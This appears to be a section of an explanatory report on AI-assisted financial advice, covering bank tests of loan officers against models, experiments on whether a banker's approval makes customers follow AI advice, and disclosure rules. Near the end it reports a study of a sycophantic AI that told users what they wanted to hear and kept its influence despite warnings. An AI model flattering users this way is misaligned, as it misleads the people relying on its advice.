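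The times are useful when workload varies for reasons unrelated to the applicants. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* uses about 146,000 retail loan applications that an algorithm assigned to officers at a large Chinese bank. Some officers were busier by chance, so the researchers could separate the effect of a heavy workload from that of difficult files. A bank with similar records could find out how many files a day its officers can handle before their decisions get worse.

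*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, recommends assigning advisers to students at random and recording both the algorithm's output and how the advisers used it. It also warns that people may rely on an algorithm differently when its error rate changes. A bank should therefore repeat its tests after it updates the model.

The most direct test is to let the model alone decide a random group of applications and compare the results. A bank would need about 9,500 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 6% and 7%. A bank with fewer loans can learn more by studying only the files on which the officer and the model disagreed, because its officers can't affect credit losses on the rest.

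When officers approve applicants whom the model would refuse, the bank only has to wait to see whether the default rate on those loans stays below the break-even point.

Refusals of loans that the model recommended are harder to check, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. The bank could lend to 50 of these applicants, chosen at random. If 10 defaulted, the officers were almost certainly right to refuse, since a group with the break-even risk of 8.2% would produce that many defaults less than one time in 100. If only two or three defaulted, the officers were probably turning away good customers.

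The test is expensive only if the officers are good at identifying borrowers who will default. The bank would expect to lose $174,000 on the 50 loans if 20% defaulted, and to make $46,500 if 5% did. The borrowers take a risk too, since some would receive loans that an officer thought they couldn't repay. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but they would also be easier to repay, so the officers' refusals would look worse than they were.

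## Do customers respond differently when a person has approved the AI's advice?

A bank that tests its officers may find that their approvals make its decisions no better or worse. It might still want to keep the approvals, because customers may take advice more seriously when it comes from a person. This matters most when the banker has the final say over the advice but the customer decides whether to follow it, for example by buying a recommended investment.

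### Ten loans at a German savings bank

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was thinking of letting customers invest in personal loans to strangers. They used real loans with known outcomes from an online lending platform, and trained a neural network on about a million of them to predict default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income, job and reason for borrowing. The model was right about 73% of the time on loans it had not been trained on. It rated each loan's risk on a seven-level scale and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

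In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They did not see its recommendation, so they could not copy it, and they earned money for correct answers. Their recommendations matched the AI's just under 60% of the time before they saw the rating and 70% afterwards. Their final advice was right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a gap that could be due to chance. The bankers had only the seven facts that the AI had, so they could not add soft information, and they spent about ten minutes in total on the ten loans.

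The researchers then approached customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, they gave each customer €100 to invest or keep. Customers decided once without advice and once with it, and some, chosen by lottery, received the result of one decision. The analysis covers 130 customers, randomly assigned to three groups.

| What customers learned about the source | Advice they received | Customers |
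|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI's own | 45 |
| A banker who worked with an AI and made the final recommendation | The bankers' most common recommendation | 42 |
| A banker, with no mention of AI | The same as the second group | 43 |

Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The gap was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. Whether the banker worked with the AI or alone made no significant difference.

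These figures for the label's effect come from only four of the ten loans. The researchers' method compares customers who saw the same advice on the same loan, but on the other six the bankers' risk rating differed from the AI's, so the first two groups saw different advice. On the four comparable loans, customers followed the advice 79.2% of the time with a banker involved and 68.3% without, before any adjustments.

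Customers were correctly advised to invest in the two loans that were repaid and to avoid the two that defaulted. One of the borrowers who defaulted was a truck driver who earned €35,000 and wanted to clear credit card debts at 22% interest. The larger effect on riskier loans therefore means that customers were more willing to turn down a tempting interest rate when a banker told them to. It doesn't show what they would have done if the banker had been wrong.

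The bankers changed the AI's recommendation on two of the ten loans. They rightly backed an engineer the AI had turned down and wrongly turned down a care worker the AI had backed. The AI and the bankers were each right on seven of the ten.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45% on a logarithmic scale, where losing the whole €100 counts far more than it does in euros. If the gain came from avoiding defaults, it amounts to roughly €8 per €100 decision. The researchers warn that the same persuasion would hurt customers if the advice were unreliable.

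### Comfort or a belief in better advice?

The labels differed in more than whether a banker was involved. Customers in both banker groups read that the banker's pay gave her no reason to mislead them. The second group also read that she could combine her expertise with the AI's information to give more accurate advice, although the bankers' advice was no more accurate.

A 2024 online follow-up experiment removed most of these differences. Its 87 German-speaking participants all received the same advice on the same ten loans, with descriptions of similar length, and the researchers told everyone that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. People still followed the advice 7.1 points more often if a banker had made the final recommendation. That is about half the effect in the branches, but the samples are small, so the gap between the two estimates may be due to chance.

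Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed how often each kind would be right. On average they said 69% for an AI, 65% for a banker and 76% for a banker using AI. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the result. The researchers also measured *emotional trust* by asking whether people felt comfortable and content relying on the adviser. Among participants who were unsure of their own choices, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, and people with more of it followed the advice more. Confident participants showed no such pattern.

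Emotional trust explains only part of the effect, which falls from 7.1 points to 5.9 after controlling for that trust. Answers to the three questions about trust in the adviser's competence were so inconsistent with each other that the researchers dropped one question. Believing that the advice was better may therefore have mattered more than the experiment could detect. Shared blame probably mattered little, since only 17% of participants thought the adviser bore any responsibility for their decision.

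People can also help customers stay with an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) studied a service at the investment firm Vanguard in which an algorithm manages the portfolio and a human adviser explains it. Vanguard assigns new clients to advisers by workload, which is close to random. Clients whose adviser had a good record of keeping clients were about 23% less likely to quit in ordinary markets, and the adviser mattered especially in turbulent markets. The advisers could not affect the algorithm's returns. Staying probably benefits clients if the service is good, but a firm that charges fees benefits either way.

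### Did Canadians notice bad advice?

A larger Canadian trial from 2024 tested good and bad advice separately. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, by the Ontario Securities Commission and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. In two waves, 7,771 adults divided an imaginary $20,000 among shares, cash, and bonds or similar investments. Most received a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI called Kai. Canadian rules require human oversight of such advice, so Alex using the tool is closest to what a firm could offer there.

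Participants followed Alex with the AI tool most closely. Their choices were 8.9% nearer to the suggestion than when Alex advised alone, or about $404 of the $20,000. This difference did not meet the stricter threshold for statistical significance that the researchers used because they made several comparisons. Participants followed Kai about as closely as Alex alone. The source of the advice did not matter more for sound advice than for unsound advice, so there is no evidence that a person's involvement helped participants tell the two apart.

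People's choices were 74% closer to the suggestion when it was sound. This doesn't necessarily show that they noticed the unsound advice, because the sound suggestions were also closer to what they wanted anyway. The table shows the proportion of money in shares.

| Type of investor | Choice without advice | Sound suggestion | Choice after it | Unsound suggestion | Choice after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
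| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 75% | 45% |

A growth investor who ignored the advice would already have been 23 points from the good suggestion and 42 from the bad one. The bad advice still led cautious investors, who should have held few shares, to put 10 points more into them, or $2,000 of the $20,000. They discounted it somewhat, moving a quarter of the way towards the bad suggestion and nearly half of the way towards the good one.

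In the first wave, participants followed the unsound advice more closely than the sound advice. The unsound advice suggested holding 20% in cash, which is about what people hold without any advice, so the researchers had to change it to 5% before the experiment worked as planned. Stated trust was not much of a guide either, since it fell by at most 2.8% after unsound advice. It fell slightly when the advice came from Kai or from Alex with the tool, but not when it came from Alex alone.

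### How much authority do people give AI themselves?

Many people now ask AI financial questions without involving a banker. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. About half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services. The researchers sorted these conversations by how much authority the user gave the AI, and one conversation could count at more than one level.

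| Level | Example of a request | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain how compound interest works | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | Advise whether to refinance a loan | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | Send £500 to a friend | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Almost nobody asked the AI to choose a savings account and move the money. The "act" requests were nearly all explicit instructions, mostly about budgeting and tracking. But general chatbots could carry out few transactions in 2025, so people had little reason to ask. The participants were also volunteers, and most were young.

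People can rely on AI even when they keep the final say. In the Canadian trial, about a third of participants had used an AI application in the past year, and 29% of those had used it for financial information or advice. Of that 29%, more than 90% said they had used the answers in financial decisions to at least a moderate extent.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026) measured this reliance in an experiment with 400 South Korean employees. Participants divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, and could then revise their choice. Two OpenAI models had produced the portfolios from the same information, but one portfolio was much riskier. About 37% of the difference between the portfolios carried over into people's final choices. Which portfolio they saw changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on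 their return for that risk. A short written explanation had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice. By choosing a model, a firm therefore partly chooses how much risk its customers take, even if each customer makes her own decision.

### When a signature does harm

Suppose a banker's name leads customers to follow 100 more yes-or-no recommendations than they would from an AI. If 70% of those recommendations are right, 70 customers avoid a mistake and 30 make one. If 40% are right, 40 avoid a mistake and 60 make one.

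As in the bakery example, 70% accuracy may still be too low for advice to lend. If a loan turns €100 into €120 when the borrower repays and into nothing when the borrower defaults, the customer comes out ahead only if recommendations to invest are right more than five times in six. At 70%, the 100 extra investments would lose €1,600 in total.

The customer cannot see how carefully the banker checked the AI's advice. An approval that took eight seconds carries the banker's name just as one that took twenty minutes does, and probably reassures the customer about as much. This gives the bank an agency problem of its own, especially if it earns money when customers buy what it recommends, because it can benefit from the banker's name without paying for the time a proper check would take.

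### What honest disclosure would tell customers

Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which interpret the EU's main law on investment services, firms that offer automated advice should give clients "a very clear explanation of the exact degree and extent of human involvement" and tell them whether and how they can ask to deal with a person. Firms should also avoid hiding this information or making it incomprehensible.

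The label "Approved by a banker" would not meet that standard. An honest label for the loans in the German experiment might read: "A computer model rated this loan using seven facts about the borrower. A banker saw the same facts and the rating, spent about a minute on the loan and made this recommendation. In our test, bankers who saw the rating were right about as often as the model alone." The last sentence matters most because, without it, customers could assume the banker's check had improved the advice.

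Firms have a reason to be vague about their use of AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust in the people and organisations that used it. The wording of the disclosure can matter too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment outside finance, average trust in the writer of a comment was 3.69 with the label "Human", 3.39 with "Human+AI", 3.06 with "AI+Human" and 2.93 with "AI". A firm that wants trust would therefore describe its service as a banker assisted by AI rather than an AI checked by a banker, even if the work were the same.

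Even accurate labels may not change what customers do. Everyone in the online follow-up to the German experiment knew that the advice was right about 70% of the time, but they still followed the banker more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study of 2,610 people who used a *sycophantic* AI, one that told them what they wanted to hear. A plain notice that they were dealing with an AI did not significantly change their opinion of it. Explicit warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered their trust but did not reduce the AI's influence.

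Customers may respond more to the style of the advice than to its stated source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 American adults judged advice on eight financial decisions. The researchers varied the style and stated source separately but kept the recommendation the same. Style had the strongest effect on ratings of the message and its safety, and participants preferred the expert style even when the advice had no source label. A language model can write in that style, so a bank should also disclose who wrote the text.

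Checking the advice itself would protect customers who never read the label. If a bank finds in its records that its recommendations to invest were right too rarely for customers to break even, it should stop putting a banker's name on them until they improve.
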